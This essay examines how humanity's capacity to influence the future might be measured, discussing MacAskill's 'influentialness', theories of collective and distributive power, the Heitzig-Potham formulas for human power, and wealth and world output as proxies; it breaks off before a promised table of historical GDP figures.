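# Measuring humanity's capacity to influence the future: wealth, power and the rate of change

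## What is being measured, and what a proxy for it must do

Humanity's capacity to influence the future is how much all the people alive at a given time could together change what happens later. The best-known claim about it comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". His reasons were that the world had never changed as fast as it had since the scientific discoveries of the previous two centuries, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history in 1984, and in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he added that we may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only we can start a civilization that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years,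 and we could also put an end to it. The Oxford philosopher MacAskill (2020) collects these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and points out that Parfit simply asserted the claim in his written work.

Nobody can directly observe humanity's capacity to influence the future, so people who want to compare periods use a countable proxy, such as wealth, energy use, technical capability, political power or the rate of change. To judge a proxy, you first need to know what it stands in for. Parfit's claim leaves that open because it combines several things: a rate (the speed of change), an ability (the power to transform our surroundings), a risk (the danger of the coming centuries) and the size of the stakes (the galaxy). Any of these could rise without the others. For example, an epidemic can change a continent within a few years without making the survivors any better able to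 influence what comes next.

The EA Forum's *hinge of history*, a reference page on a discussion site about how to do the most good, describes the hinge as a time when humanity has "disproportionate influence over the long-term future". This shorter definition also leaves open what to measure, because the influence could be disproportionate to the number of people alive, the resources they have, or the length of the period, and each gives a different quantity.

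### Four quantities

Aggregate capacity is the total that everyone alive at a given time could change about later events, whether or not they do. It includes the capacity for harm as well as good. A nuclear arsenal counts even if nobody ever fires it. Capacity per person is the total divided by the population, and it can fall while the total rises.

The gap between those two is easy to overlook, and MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, has a good example of it. The 20th century may have been "a bigger deal" than the 17th. But only about a fifth as many people were alive in the 17th, so someone who wanted to shape the long-run future might have had more effect then. Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that the events of the 20th century changed the later course of history three times as much as those of the 17th. Five times as many people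 shared in that effect, so each of them accounts, on average, for three-fifths of what a person in the 17th century does. The 20th century's total would have to be more than five times as large before its average inhabitant came out ahead. (An average is still not quite what MacAskill is after. He has in mind one well-meaning person who is trying to shape the future, and that person could do much better or worse than the average.)

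MacAskill's term "influentialness" means how much expected good one can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the good each possible result would bring, weighted by how likely that result is. Influentialness is therefore a measure of good per unit of resources, rather than of any kind of change per person.

Exercised influence, the last of the four, is the difference that people at a given time actually made. MacAskill distinguishes it from influentialness with a hypothetical person in 1910 who knows what Hitler will go on to do and has the chance to talk him out of politics, but doesn't take it. That person was highly influential in MacAskill's sense but made no difference.

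### Influentialness in more detail

The definition is awkward because MacAskill designed it to help decide whether a person who wants to do good should spend money now or invest it so that someone can spend more later. This purpose is clear in his 2019 version, which counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, to be used directly and not invested, to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second. A longtermist is someone who cares above all about effects on the very long-run future.

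He leaves investment out with good reason, because counting it would make the earlier date rank higher in every comparison, as long as returns stayed reliable. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and an early donor could always pass the larger sum to a later one.

MacAskill ties the idea to a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a donor does depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly further spending loses its effect, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the moment. In the usual textbook form of such a model, the expected good at time *t* is

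*s* × *x*^(1−η) / (1−η)

where *x* is the amount spent, η (take it to lie between 0 and 1) sets how quickly returns fall, and *s* is the scale factor at time *t*. Influentialness is *s*. What a whole generation could do depends on *x* as well, so the two can move in opposite directions. If a later generation has a hundred times the resources and each unit does a tenth as much good, then, leaving falling returns aside, it can do ten times as much good in total. It is still the less influential generation. Anyone who reads a rise in world wealth as a rise in influentialness has made a mistake, and so has anyone who reads a fall in influentialness as a loss of collective power.

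The definition also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the opportunity to shape humanity's entire future but has no way of finding this out. He calls such a time pivotal, because a great deal depends on what happens in it, but not influential, because nobody living then could deliberately turn resources into that much expected good. In the 2019 post he makes a similar point about real hunter-gatherers, who could perhaps have sped up technological progress more than anyone can now. They could not have known that inventing things was a good way to help people in the distant future, and he notes that nobody had the concept of expected value before the 17th century.

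Aggregate capacity depends on knowledge in the same way, but only partly. It includes know-how, since people who can make vaccines can bring about things that people without vaccines cannot. It is less clear whether it includes foresight, the ability to tell which of one's acts will matter. Output and energy figures reflect know-how to some extent but hardly reflect foresight, so a rise in either figure is poor evidence that foresight improved.

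Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, finds the definition less clear than it seems. One reason is that "expected" could refer to our probabilities or those of the people being judged. MacAskill uses ours, but he also argues that people in 1600 were less influential because they knew so little. By our probabilities, their ignorance didn't reduce the good they could have done. It only made them less likely to pick the best option. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had been trying to do the most good, and then using our beliefs to judge how good that choice was. This seems workable, although it attributes to people in 1600 an aim that few of them had.

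He has more trouble distinguishing spending from investing, and I think anyone who tried to apply that distinction to real history would too.

 

MacAskill counts time spent winning over more altruists as investment. He also lists the chance to shape values in 1600, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible case of high direct influence. Mogensen sees no strict contradiction, but he wonders why anyone would classify the two differently. The obvious definition of investment, using resources for a distant payoff, doesn't separate them, because for a longtermist nearly everything worth doing has a distant payoff.

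The same distinction explains how later people could be more influential than the earlier people who shaped them, even though causes run forward in time. Mogensen argues that the technical definition allows this because much of what earlier people could achieve ran through the opportunities, abilities and goals of their successors, and all of that can be counted as investment. Aggregate capacity, by contrast, includes whatever people could change later, whether by spending, saving or teaching their children.

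### What counts as a unit

"A unit of resources" has to mean the same thing in 1600 and today, which a unit of money does not. MacAskill's 2019 post proposes one megajoule of stored, usable energy as a working definition. The energy can take different forms in different periods, such as grain in the past, oil today and perhaps antimatter in the future. A megajoule is about 240 kilocalories, or roughly a tenth of what an adult eats in a day.

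The choice of unit affects the answer. A megajoule was a larger fraction of humanity's resources in 1600 than it is now. If a given fraction of the world's resources does equal good in both periods, a megajoule does more good in the earlier one, but there is no difference if the unit is a millionth of the world's resources. MacAskill himself reasons in fractions in the later chapter when he suggests that people today may have unusual leverage because their resources are a larger fraction of the total than anyone's would be in a future interstellar civilization.

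### Levels, shares and two kinds of power

A level measure has a total for all humanity that can go up or down. The amount of bread a town bakes is a level, for example, because every household can have more of it than last year. A share measure gives each party's portion of a total, like the percentages in a council election, which add up to a hundred however many people vote.

The two measures can give very different results for the same money. The fund that grows 17,000-fold in 200 years could buy 17,000 times as much at the end. But if its return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of that economy, and so its weight against everybody else's money, grows only about sevenfold, by MacAskill's figures.

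Political theorists draw a related distinction between power to and power over. Power to is the ability to bring something about, as when neighbours can mend a shared roof. Power over is the ability to make other people do something, as when a manager can make an employee stay late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces both through the literature. Two well-known definitions describe power over. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone could carry out his will despite resistance, and the political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Others describe power to. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future apparent good, and Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert. Some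 theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, while others think the word has two meanings that no single account can cover.

The difference between power to do things and power over others matters in practice for a measure of humanity's capacity. Everyone's power to do things can grow at once, but one party gains power over another at the other's expense, and the gain may add nothing to what the two can do in total.

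A wealth figure can be good evidence of what people can make but bad evidence of whom they can outbid. The political scientist Peter Morriss holds that reducing power to resources is a fallacy. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that it is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. He says the power of money is relative to its distribution. For example, if the savings of every bidder at a house auction double overnight, none of them is more likely to win. Doubling a town's stock of bricks, however, would let it build more houses.

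### Five checks on a proxy

Wealth, energy, political control and the rate of change all have defenders as measures of humanity's capacity. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Can its total for humanity change? A share measure fails here by construction, because the shares add up to one in every century. It can show that power has become more concentrated. It cannot show that humanity has more or less of it.

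2. Does it track ability, or only use? The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". Most historical records are of use: the fuel people burned, the goods they made, the wars they fought. Use gives a floor, since people were evidently able to do what they did. How far their ability went beyond it is a further question, and the gap may differ from one period to the next.

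3. Does it concern lasting effects? Persistence is how long an effect lasts before later events erase it. MacAskill's 2019 post lists the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, where a few dozen delegates drafted the constitution of the United States, among the candidates for a highly influential moment. The energy they used that summer was trivial. A measure that counts a megajoule of heating and a megajoule of constitution-writing alike has no room for that difference.

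4. Can anyone estimate it for distant periods? Parfit's claim covers the whole of history. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on MacAskill's post, puts the age of our species at about 2,000 centuries, and written records cover only the last fifty or so. Influentialness does badly on this check, because it calls for judgements about the options and beliefs of people who left no account of either.

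5. Could it rise while capacity falls? Suppose that a world government adopts a constitution that nobody can ever amend. That would be a case of lock-in, an event after which some feature of civilization can no longer change. People born afterwards might have far more wealth and energy than their ancestors, and much less left to decide.

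## Whether power can be added up across people and generations

Any proxy for humanity's capacity makes sense only if there is a total to approximate. On one old view of power, whatever one person gains, someone else loses, so the total never changes and is not worth tracking.

Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds the view that power is zero-sum in several traditions. According to the historian Benedict Anderson, traditional Javanese thought held that the quantity of power in the universe is constant, so concentrating it in one place reduces it elsewhere. The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, believed the same about wealth. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations, rejected the mercantilist view of wealth but kept the one about power. He argued that two states can both grow richer, but that what matters politically is how this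 changes their relative positions.

The fixed-sum view fits some cases, such as war, which only one side can win, and fame, which is worth little if everybody has it. But Read points out that the usual definitions of power don't imply it. Hobbes's definition doesn't mention anyone else's loss, and even Dahl's applies to a teacher whose pupil ends up better off. Read traces the fixed-sum view to how political scientists studied power in the 1950s and 1960s. They needed something they could observe, so they looked at who got their way when people wanted opposite things. Every such contest has a loser, so a measure based on these contests will show a fixed sum whether or not the total amount of power is fixed.

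### Parsons, Mills and Mann

The best-known exchange on the subject was about the United States. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small circle at the top of business, the armed forces and government made the decisions that mattered most. Mills wrote in *The Structure of Power in American Society* that power has to do with the decisions people make about the arrangements they live under and the events of their times, and that the basic problem is who makes them. That question is about how power is divided among people. But Mills also noted that some events are beyond human decision, so the number of things people can decide could grow.

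The Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons reviewed Mills's book in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957). He objected that Mills saw power only as something one group holds at another's expense. Parsons argued that a society also has to produce power, and can use it for ends that its members share. The encyclopedia entry *Collective and distributive power* defines Parsons's term "distributive power" as "power by A over B", and his term "collective power" as "the power of A and B together", which grows when they cooperate.

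Parsons later compared power to bank credit. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, but the customers still treat their balances as money, so the total amount of money grows. *The Concept of Influence* applies the comparison to influence, which rests on people's trust in whoever is speaking, and argues that neither influence nor power is a fixed sum. People who trust their leaders give them a general authority to act, and the leaders can then start projects that they could never have persuaded everyone to approve individually. Just as a bank can fail if all its customers want their cash on the same day, a government that everyone stops trusting at once can lose most of its power without any rival gaining it.

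In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called Parsons's account at least as partisan as the one it was meant to replace, because Parsons dismissed most of the points in dispute as unimportant. This criticism seems fair, because knowing that a society can gain power collectively doesn't tell you who will control it.

The historical sociologist Michael Mann adopted both terms in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) and argued that the two kinds of power tend to grow together. People who want to achieve something jointly need an organisation, and somebody has to coordinate it. The coordinator gains power over the rest, who often can't resist because they have no organisation of their own. An irrigation system, for example, might double a valley's harvest and also leave one family in charge of the sluices.

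In the encyclopedia's summary of Parsons, people who cooperate gain joint power over a third party. If the third party is another group of people, humanity as a whole may have gained nothing. In Machiavelli's Rome, as Read describes it, the Senate and the people could both become more powerful, but only by conquering someone else. Mann's definition of collective power also includes joint power over nature, which people can gain without anyone else losing power.

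### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, denied that even power over nature adds up in this way. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, with nature as the tool. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Some people can withhold the first two from others or use them against others. Contraception lets the living influence whether later people exist and, if they use it for selective breeding, what those people are like.

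Lewis then asks readers to picture the human race across time, from its first appearance to its extinction. Each generation has power over later ones and limits the power of earlier ones by altering what it inherited and breaking with tradition. So the human race as a whole has no power that simply grows for as long as the race survives. If the people of one age learned to make their descendants whatever they pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, even with wonderful machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them. The last generations would also have the fewest successors to influence.

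To test this with a toy case, take ten questions about a valley 200 years from now, such as where the river will run, whether the forest will still be there and which language people will speak. Suppose that each answer depends only on chance (including nature), only on the people alive today, or only on the people born later.

| Who settles the question | At first | Shared gain | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
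| Chance or nature | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| People alive today | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| People born later | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In the "shared gain" column, better flood defences and medicine have cut the number of questions left to chance from seven to two. People today settle two more questions than before, people born later settle three more, and neither group has taken any from the other. Lewis's conclusion would follow if the number left to chance could never fall, but he gives no reason to think so.

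In the "takeover" column, chance loses just as many questions, but people today settle all those not left to chance. They have taken five questions from chance and two from their descendants. Humans settle eight of the ten questions in both columns, so measuring only the total would not distinguish the two. Lewis is still right that growing power over nature doesn't guarantee later people any of it, and that an earlier generation can gain more than humanity does in total.

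He is also right that shared gains of this kind can run out. Once nothing is left to chance, one person can gain power only if someone else loses it, unless new questions arise. New questions do arise, such as who can use which radio frequency, which nobody had to decide in 1600. His point about conditioning is harder to fit into any count, because people whose ancestors shaped what they want may still have many options. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* includes a similar idea, which MacAskill credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. On this view, the most pivotal time is when people learn to engineer the next generation's motivations and values, perhaps through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

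The toy case gives each question to a single party, but many real outcomes depend on two. There will be a forest in 200 years only if people plant it now and their descendants leave it standing. Either generation can prevent it, so adding their powers together would count the forest twice. It makes more sense to compare aggregate capacity at two dates than to add the figures, as with bank balances from January and February.

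### A formula for individual power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed a formula for total human power. They designed it as an objective for AI systems, which would act to increase the total. They gave a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived a revised version largely from axioms, which are conditions they think any such measure should meet.

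The revised version starts from a model of the world, which lists the states the world could be in and the probability of moving from one to another, given what everyone does. A goal is the set of states in which it has been attained. For each person and goal, *C* is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, discounted for every step they have to wait. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the person actually wants, but it does require a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of each other. *C* therefore reflects what they would manage, not what a perfect planner could. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, lengthening a menu of options eventually makes a person less powerful, because they pick the wrong one too often.

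Individual power, *I*, combines the values of *C* for all of a person's possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal the person might fail to attain counts for less than its probability. The logarithm gives the result in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two guaranteed outcomes.

Suppose a person is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose. Each *C* is 1, the sum is 4, and *I* is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If they have only a 50% chance of attaining the goal they choose, then with ζ = 2 each goal contributes 0.5² = 0.25, the sum is 1, and *I* is 0 bits. By this measure they have no more power than someone with a single certain outcome and no choice. With ζ = 1 they would have 1 bit, the same as someone with two certain options.

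(Both calculations leave out the discount for waiting. They also leave out a rule that every state must belong to some goal, so that a person has always attained at least one. With that rule in force, *I* can't fall below zero.)

Seven axioms lead to the formula for *I*. The labels of the goals don't matter, power rises with each *C*, and adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing. Power also rises if a person gets better at attaining a goal they were already likely to attain and equally worse at a less likely one. This preference for reliability is why ζ has to exceed 1. Discounting everything alike must never change which of two situations gives more power. A technical condition lets each goal contribute separately to the sum. Under the last axiom, power in unrelated situations adds up. Someone with four certain options in one situation and two in another has eight combinations,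 which is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that only this formula meets all seven axioms, apart from the choice of unit and of ζ. The formula for *C* has a weaker basis, since their axioms allow several forms and they took the simplest.

Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ at 2 treats nature as a holder of power, much as the toy case does. If a person chooses freely among four outcomes, *I* is 2 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, *I* is 0. If the outcome is random whatever they do, each *C* is 1/4, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and *I* is −2 bits, as far below zero as free choice is above it. They interpret the random case as one in which nature has all the power. A person who gains control of such an outcome goes from −2 bits to 2 without taking power from anyone else, and Lewis's argument does not allow for such a gain.

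### From one person to everybody

The total for everyone at a given time is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

with one term in the sum for each person. More power makes a person's term smaller, so the people with the least power have the most effect on the result, and ξ (xi) sets how strong this tilt is. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each give a *P* of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, their powers still add up to 4, but *P* is about −0.09.

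Heitzig and Potham want *P* to favor people with less power. Their axioms require the total to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, and to stay the same when a person with unlimited power is added. They especially protect a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, if someone drops from one bit of power to zero, no gain by one other person with one bit can make up for it. With ξ = 3, even gains by seven such people cannot. People with many options get less protection. According to the 2025 paper, taking one option from someone who has many can be made up for by giving two to a person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many.

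This is a poor way to measure aggregate capacity, though it may be a sensible way to measure fairness. Every person adds a positive term to the sum, so an extra person with any finite amount of power lowers *P*. If the population grows eightfold, roughly as the world's has since 1800, and everyone keeps the same individual power, *P* falls by 3 bits, whatever the value of ξ. Yet eight times as many equally able people can presumably do more between them. Heitzig and Potham say that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, and this looks like one of them.

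Long-term power, *L*, extends the total over time:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^(*u*−*t*) 2^(−η*P*))^ρ]

The sum runs over every period *u* from the present, *t*, onwards. The discount factor γ (gamma) is less than 1 and gives later periods less weight, while η (eta) gives extra weight to periods in which people have little power. E is the average over possible futures, and ρ (rho) gives extra weight to the bad ones. At a discount of 1 percent a year, the year 100 years from now has about 37 percent of the weight of this year, and the year 1,000 years from now has about 0.004 percent. One of the axioms, impatience, is that moving power to an earlier period always raises the total, so when generations compete for power, the measure favours the earlier ones by assumption.

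Extra periods lower *L*, just as extra people lower *P*, so a long history scores below a short one even if people have the same power throughout both. These effects matter a great deal when comparing centuries, but not much when comparing two actions that affect the same people over the same length of time.

Nobody could compute these quantities for a real society. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states of the world, and 2^1,024 sets of states that could serve as goals. You would also need the probability of every change of state, and a prediction of what each person would do in pursuit of each goal. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment used a small grid with one simulated person, a robot, a key and a locked door. They left larger worlds to later work.

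Even with more computing power, someone would have to choose which goals to list. If "live in Paris" is the only goal listed and a person is certain to attain it, they have 0 bits of power. If the list has a separate goal for each of the city's twenty districts, and the person could be sure of attaining whichever one they chose, they have 4.3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest, as one alternative, making each possible state a goal. A comparison between 1600 and today would still need one list for both periods, including many things that nobody in 1600 had thought of.

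### Changing things and getting what you want

An older measure, "empowerment", does not depend on goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into future states of the world. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment depends only on how many different futures the person can bring about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects empowerment to individual power through goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. The paper proves that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment and that, for equally likely goals that exclude one another, it can never fall below a minimum that depends on individual power. So people who can reliably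 get whatever they might want must also be able to change what happens.

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine someone with four possible goals, three steps in which to act, and a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. The board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment, while controls that let them attain any of the goals give only 3.7 bits. In simulations with 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each, the measures tended to rise and fall together, but empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation in only 58 percent of the environments.

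People can change the composition of the atmosphere a great deal, but they are much worse at agreeing on a composition and then achieving it. Aggregate capacity includes both abilities. Proxies such as energy use, which track how much people change the world, are weak evidence of how well they can direct those changes.

### Conflict and coordination

Suppose two towns on opposite banks of a river want a bridge, and there are four possible sites. If either town could decide alone, it would have four goals it could be certain of achieving, or 2 bits by the formula for *I*. The towns acting together would also have just 2 bits, because there is only one bridge. Adding their separate powers would overstate this as 4 bits, enough for sixteen different results.

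Now suppose that each town has a veto, is equally likely to prefer any of the four sites, and blocks the other three. Whichever site one town wants, the other accepts it with probability 1/4. With ζ = 2, each town's power falls to −2 bits, the same as if the site were chosen by lot. The probability that no bridge is built is 3/4.

Hobbes wrote, "Equal powers opposed, destroy one another." Read quotes this as a perfect statement of the fixed-sum view, but it better describes a loss for both sides, since neither gains what the other loses.

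Groups can also fail to use their capacity even when nobody is stopping them. Dowding, whom Read cites, uses the term "blame fallacy" for the assumption that if a group is powerless, a more powerful one must be stopping it. For example, a thousand households might never start digging a canal, even though each would be willing to help if the others did.

Heitzig and Potham's *P* depends only on individual powers, so it would fall when the towns block each other, but it would not measure what they could do by agreeing. In a footnote, they suggest remedying this by giving every group its own goals and measuring its power as well. They don't develop the idea, and the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each additional person.

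Removing every veto would not necessarily let people do more. Read argues that the losers of an election will concede only if the rules protect their ability to act and give them some hope of winning later. He counts stable rules of this kind among the hardest political achievements. A town that could never block anything might refuse to pay for the bridge, or fight over it. So a veto can stop the towns from building one bridge but also keep them making decisions together.

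How much to subtract for conflict depends on what "could together change" means in the definition of aggregate capacity. If it means what people could do if they all agreed, conflict subtracts nothing, and the people of 1914 had the power to keep the peace. If it means what they could do given how they actually treat one another, then treaties, courts and trust are part of capacity, which can collapse even while every factory is still standing. Proxies based on resources are closer to the first meaning, because they add up resources without subtracting for conflict. When two rival countries each double their armies to keep up with the other, spending and fuel use rise in both, but neither becomes more likely to win.

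## Measuring capacity by wealth and output

Wealth looks like a good proxy for humanity's capacity to influence the future because people can use it for many purposes. The same fortune can pay for a dam, a university, an army or a newspaper, and its owner doesn't have to choose in advance. A single measure of wealth might therefore capture most of what people could have done in 1600 or could do today, even if we don't know what they wanted to change.

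In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes lists riches among the "instrumental" powers, which people acquire through talent or luck and then use to acquire more. But he argues that riches are power only when their owner is generous, because that power depends on the friends and servants his generosity wins. A miser has nobody to defend him, and his money makes him a target for the envious.

### Command over labour

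Adam Smith wrote in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "Wealth, as Mr. Hobbes says, is power," but added that someone who inherits a great fortune doesn't necessarily inherit civil or military power. The fortune directly gives the heir the power to buy, which Smith describes as a command over other people's labour or its produce. In *Unto This Last* (1860), the critic John Ruskin imagined a landowner with plenty of gold and nobody willing to work for him. The gold is useless to him, so he has to grow his own food, and his palaces fall into ruin.

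If wealth is command over labour, one person's wealth can grow enormously, but humanity's is limited by the total hours people work. On an island with 1,000 adults who each work 2,000 hours a year, one islander could become rich enough to hire almost all the others. But the islanders together can command only 2 million hours a year, because there is nobody else to hire. That total would rise only if the population grew or people worked longer days.

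Command over labour and command over its produce, which Smith treats as the same thing, are roughly equivalent at any one time but diverge over centuries. If the islanders invent a better plough and the harvest doubles, they can all command twice as much grain, but the total labour available is still 2 million hours. Grain measures their power to do things, while hours of other people's work measure power over others.

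Smith also recommended labour as the yardstick for comparing values across centuries, but it gives an odd result when applied to a whole economy. Dividing the value of a year's output by the hourly wage expresses that output in hours of labour. If wages make up 60 percent of all income, the answer is about 1.7 times the hours people actually worked. If wages then fall to 30 percent of income while output and hours worked stay the same, the answer doubles. The economy seems twice as rich, but only because the hourly wage has halved.

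### Claims on income that nobody has produced yet

Wealth seems to bear on the future more directly than labour does, since people hold it for what it will bring them. The sociologist Manduca (2023), in *Wealth as Control of the Future*, defines it as a legally enforceable claim on income that people have yet to produce. Past events, such as saving or inheritance, determine who holds the claim, while its value depends on expectations about the future. On this view, $10 million earning 6 percent is a right to roughly $600,000 a year for ever.

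The usual way to price a claim to future income is to add up the expected payments, reducing each one according to how long the owner has to wait for it. A house that brings in $12,000 a year forever is worth $240,000 if the discount rate, the yearly reduction for waiting, is 5 percent. If the rate falls to 3 percent, the price rises to $400,000, which makes the owner much richer even though the house itself hasn't changed.

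The discounting also means that the price of wealth mostly measures control of the next few decades, though wealth itself may be control of the future, as Manduca's title has it. At 5 percent, half of the house's value comes from about the first 14 years of rent, and less than 1 percent comes from rent after the first century.

Many of these claims cancel when you add them up. Suppose Anna owns a farm worth $100,000 and owes Ben $60,000, while Ben has promised Carla a pension worth $40,000. Anna's net wealth is $40,000, Ben's is $20,000 and Carla's is $40,000. The total is $100,000, the value of the farm. If Anna's debt were twice as large, Ben would be richer and Anna poorer, but the total would be the same.

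Public pensions work the same way on a much larger scale. Manduca cites an estimate that future Social Security payments to Americans were worth $42 trillion in 2016, compared with $79 trillion for all the wealth they could sell. He is right to count the pensions as wealth for the people who will receive them, because they can plan their lives around the money. But somebody has to pay the taxes or contributions that fund the pensions, so for humanity as a whole the two cancel out. What remains is real assets, such as land, buildings and machines, and the ability to produce things with them.

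Company shares don't cancel out as neatly, because a company is often worth more than the cost of replacing its buildings and machines. Some of the difference reflects know-how and good organisation, which are real abilities, but some reflects a right to charge other people. When a drug patent expires, its owner loses income and patients pay less, but the factory can make as many pills as before.

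Manduca treats the ratio of a country's private wealth to its yearly output (GDP) as a measure of how much future production its present residents have already claimed. Norway and Switzerland had nearly the same income per person in 2019, but the average resident had about $203,000 of private wealth in Norway and more than $450,000 in Switzerland. This doesn't show that the Swiss could do twice as much, because a high ratio can come either from new factories, which will raise output later, or from turning more of the same future income into assets that people can buy and sell. Manduca wants further research to separate these two causes.

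People alive today can trade claims on the output of 2100 among themselves, and their laws may influence who receives it, but as a group they can't consume it before it is produced. They can only use up what they would otherwise leave to later generations.

### Capital as relative power

In *Differential accumulation and dominant capital*, a chapter of their book *Capital as Power* (2009), the political economists Nitzan and Bichler conclude that capital is not a quantity of productive things. They point out that replacing what capitalists own usually costs a small fraction of its market value, and that over time the two amounts tend to move in opposite directions. They also don't think dividing a fortune by consumer prices helps much, because very rich people consume only a small part of what they have.

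One proposal measures power by comparing an owner or group with the average owner. If the average holding is $5 million, a group with $5 billion has 1,000 times the power of an average owner. Someone who owns 1 percent of all capital has twice the power of someone who owns 0.5 percent. By this measure, accumulation means growing faster than everyone else, so an owner whose profits rise by 15 percent while others' rise by 30 percent has fallen behind.

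Comparing shares of wealth is a reasonable way to find out who is gaining power relative to others, although power is unlikely to be exactly proportional to ownership. In a company where a simple majority decides, an owner with 51 percent of the votes can control everything. Shares can't measure humanity's total capacity, however, because a disaster that killed half the owners and destroyed half the factories could leave every share unchanged.

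### What to count

A total for humanity must therefore measure real assets or real production. One choice is between the stock of wealth and the yearly flow of output, which can diverge within the same country. In France, according to Manduca, private wealth fell from about seven years' output around 1900 to two years' in 1950, and was back to almost six by 2010. War damage explains part of the fall, but the ratio stayed low for decades after the damage ended. Changes in asset prices and in the law can greatly alter the stock of wealth without changing what anyone is able to do.

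A stock of wealth is also harder for a whole society to use than for one person. One person can sell a house to pay for an operation, but if everybody tried to sell at once, there would be no buyers, and the country would have no more surgeons than before. Output is the safer measure for humanity as a whole because it at least measures what people made, though it leaves out what they could have made with idle land or workers.

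Aggregate capacity is a total, so it should be measured by gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Output per person is also useful because people need some output just to stay alive, and only the remainder is free for other purposes. A million people living at the edge of hunger may produce more in total than 100,000 prosperous people and still have less to spare for building a canal.

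Prices are a bigger problem, because money can be a poor measure of value over time. Smith gives the example of an Elizabethan law that required colleges to take a third of the rent on their leases in corn. By the 18th century, that third was worth nearly twice as much as the two-thirds they took in money. The money rents had lost about three-quarters of their value, mainly because the American mines had made silver so plentiful. Smith thought corn a better standard than silver from one century to the next, since it feeds workers in every period, but a worse one from year to year, since harvests vary.

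Distance causes the same problem as time. Smith noted that half an ounce of silver in Canton might buy more labour and necessities than a whole ounce in London. Economists now deal with this by using purchasing-power prices, which value the same goods equally wherever people buy them. These prices are right for measuring what people in Canton could do at home, but not for measuring whether a merchant from Canton could outbid a Londoner for a ship, because the seller would want silver at the going rate.

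Anyone using wealth to measure capacity also has to decide whether to count people and nature. Manduca leaves out human capital, the value of people's skills and training, because nobody has an enforceable claim to the income it may bring. This makes sense for his purpose but not for measuring capacity, since a surgeon can operate whether or not anyone owns her future earnings. Slavery shows how misleading the legal test can be. When the United States abolished it in 1865, slaveholders lost property worth a great deal of money, but the people they had claimed to own kept their skills and gained the right to decide how to use them.

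Natural capital, such as forests, soil and minerals, is harder to account for. If it is left out, a country can fell all its timber, record the sales as output and subtract nothing for the lost forest. Including it at today's prices would make the people of 1600 look immensely rich, because nearly all the world's oil was still in the ground, even though they had no way to use most of it. A natural resource adds to people's capacity only once they know how to use it, so its value in a measure of capacity depends on the technology of the time.

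### World population and output since 10,000 BC

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, produced one of the few series of world GDP that cover all of human history. He multiplied Michael Kremer's population estimates by estimates of income per person. For the years after 1820, he used Angus Maddison's reconstructions of historical national accounts. For earlier dates, he inferred income from population growth, assuming that the relationship between the two from 1820 to the Second World War had also held before 1820. In that period, the world's population grew faster when income was higher, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person.

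The table gives his figures in 1990 dollars at purchasing-power prices. The margins of error come from HYDE, another population database, so they apply only roughly to the figures beside them. Toby Newberry lists these margins in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, a survey of the available data.

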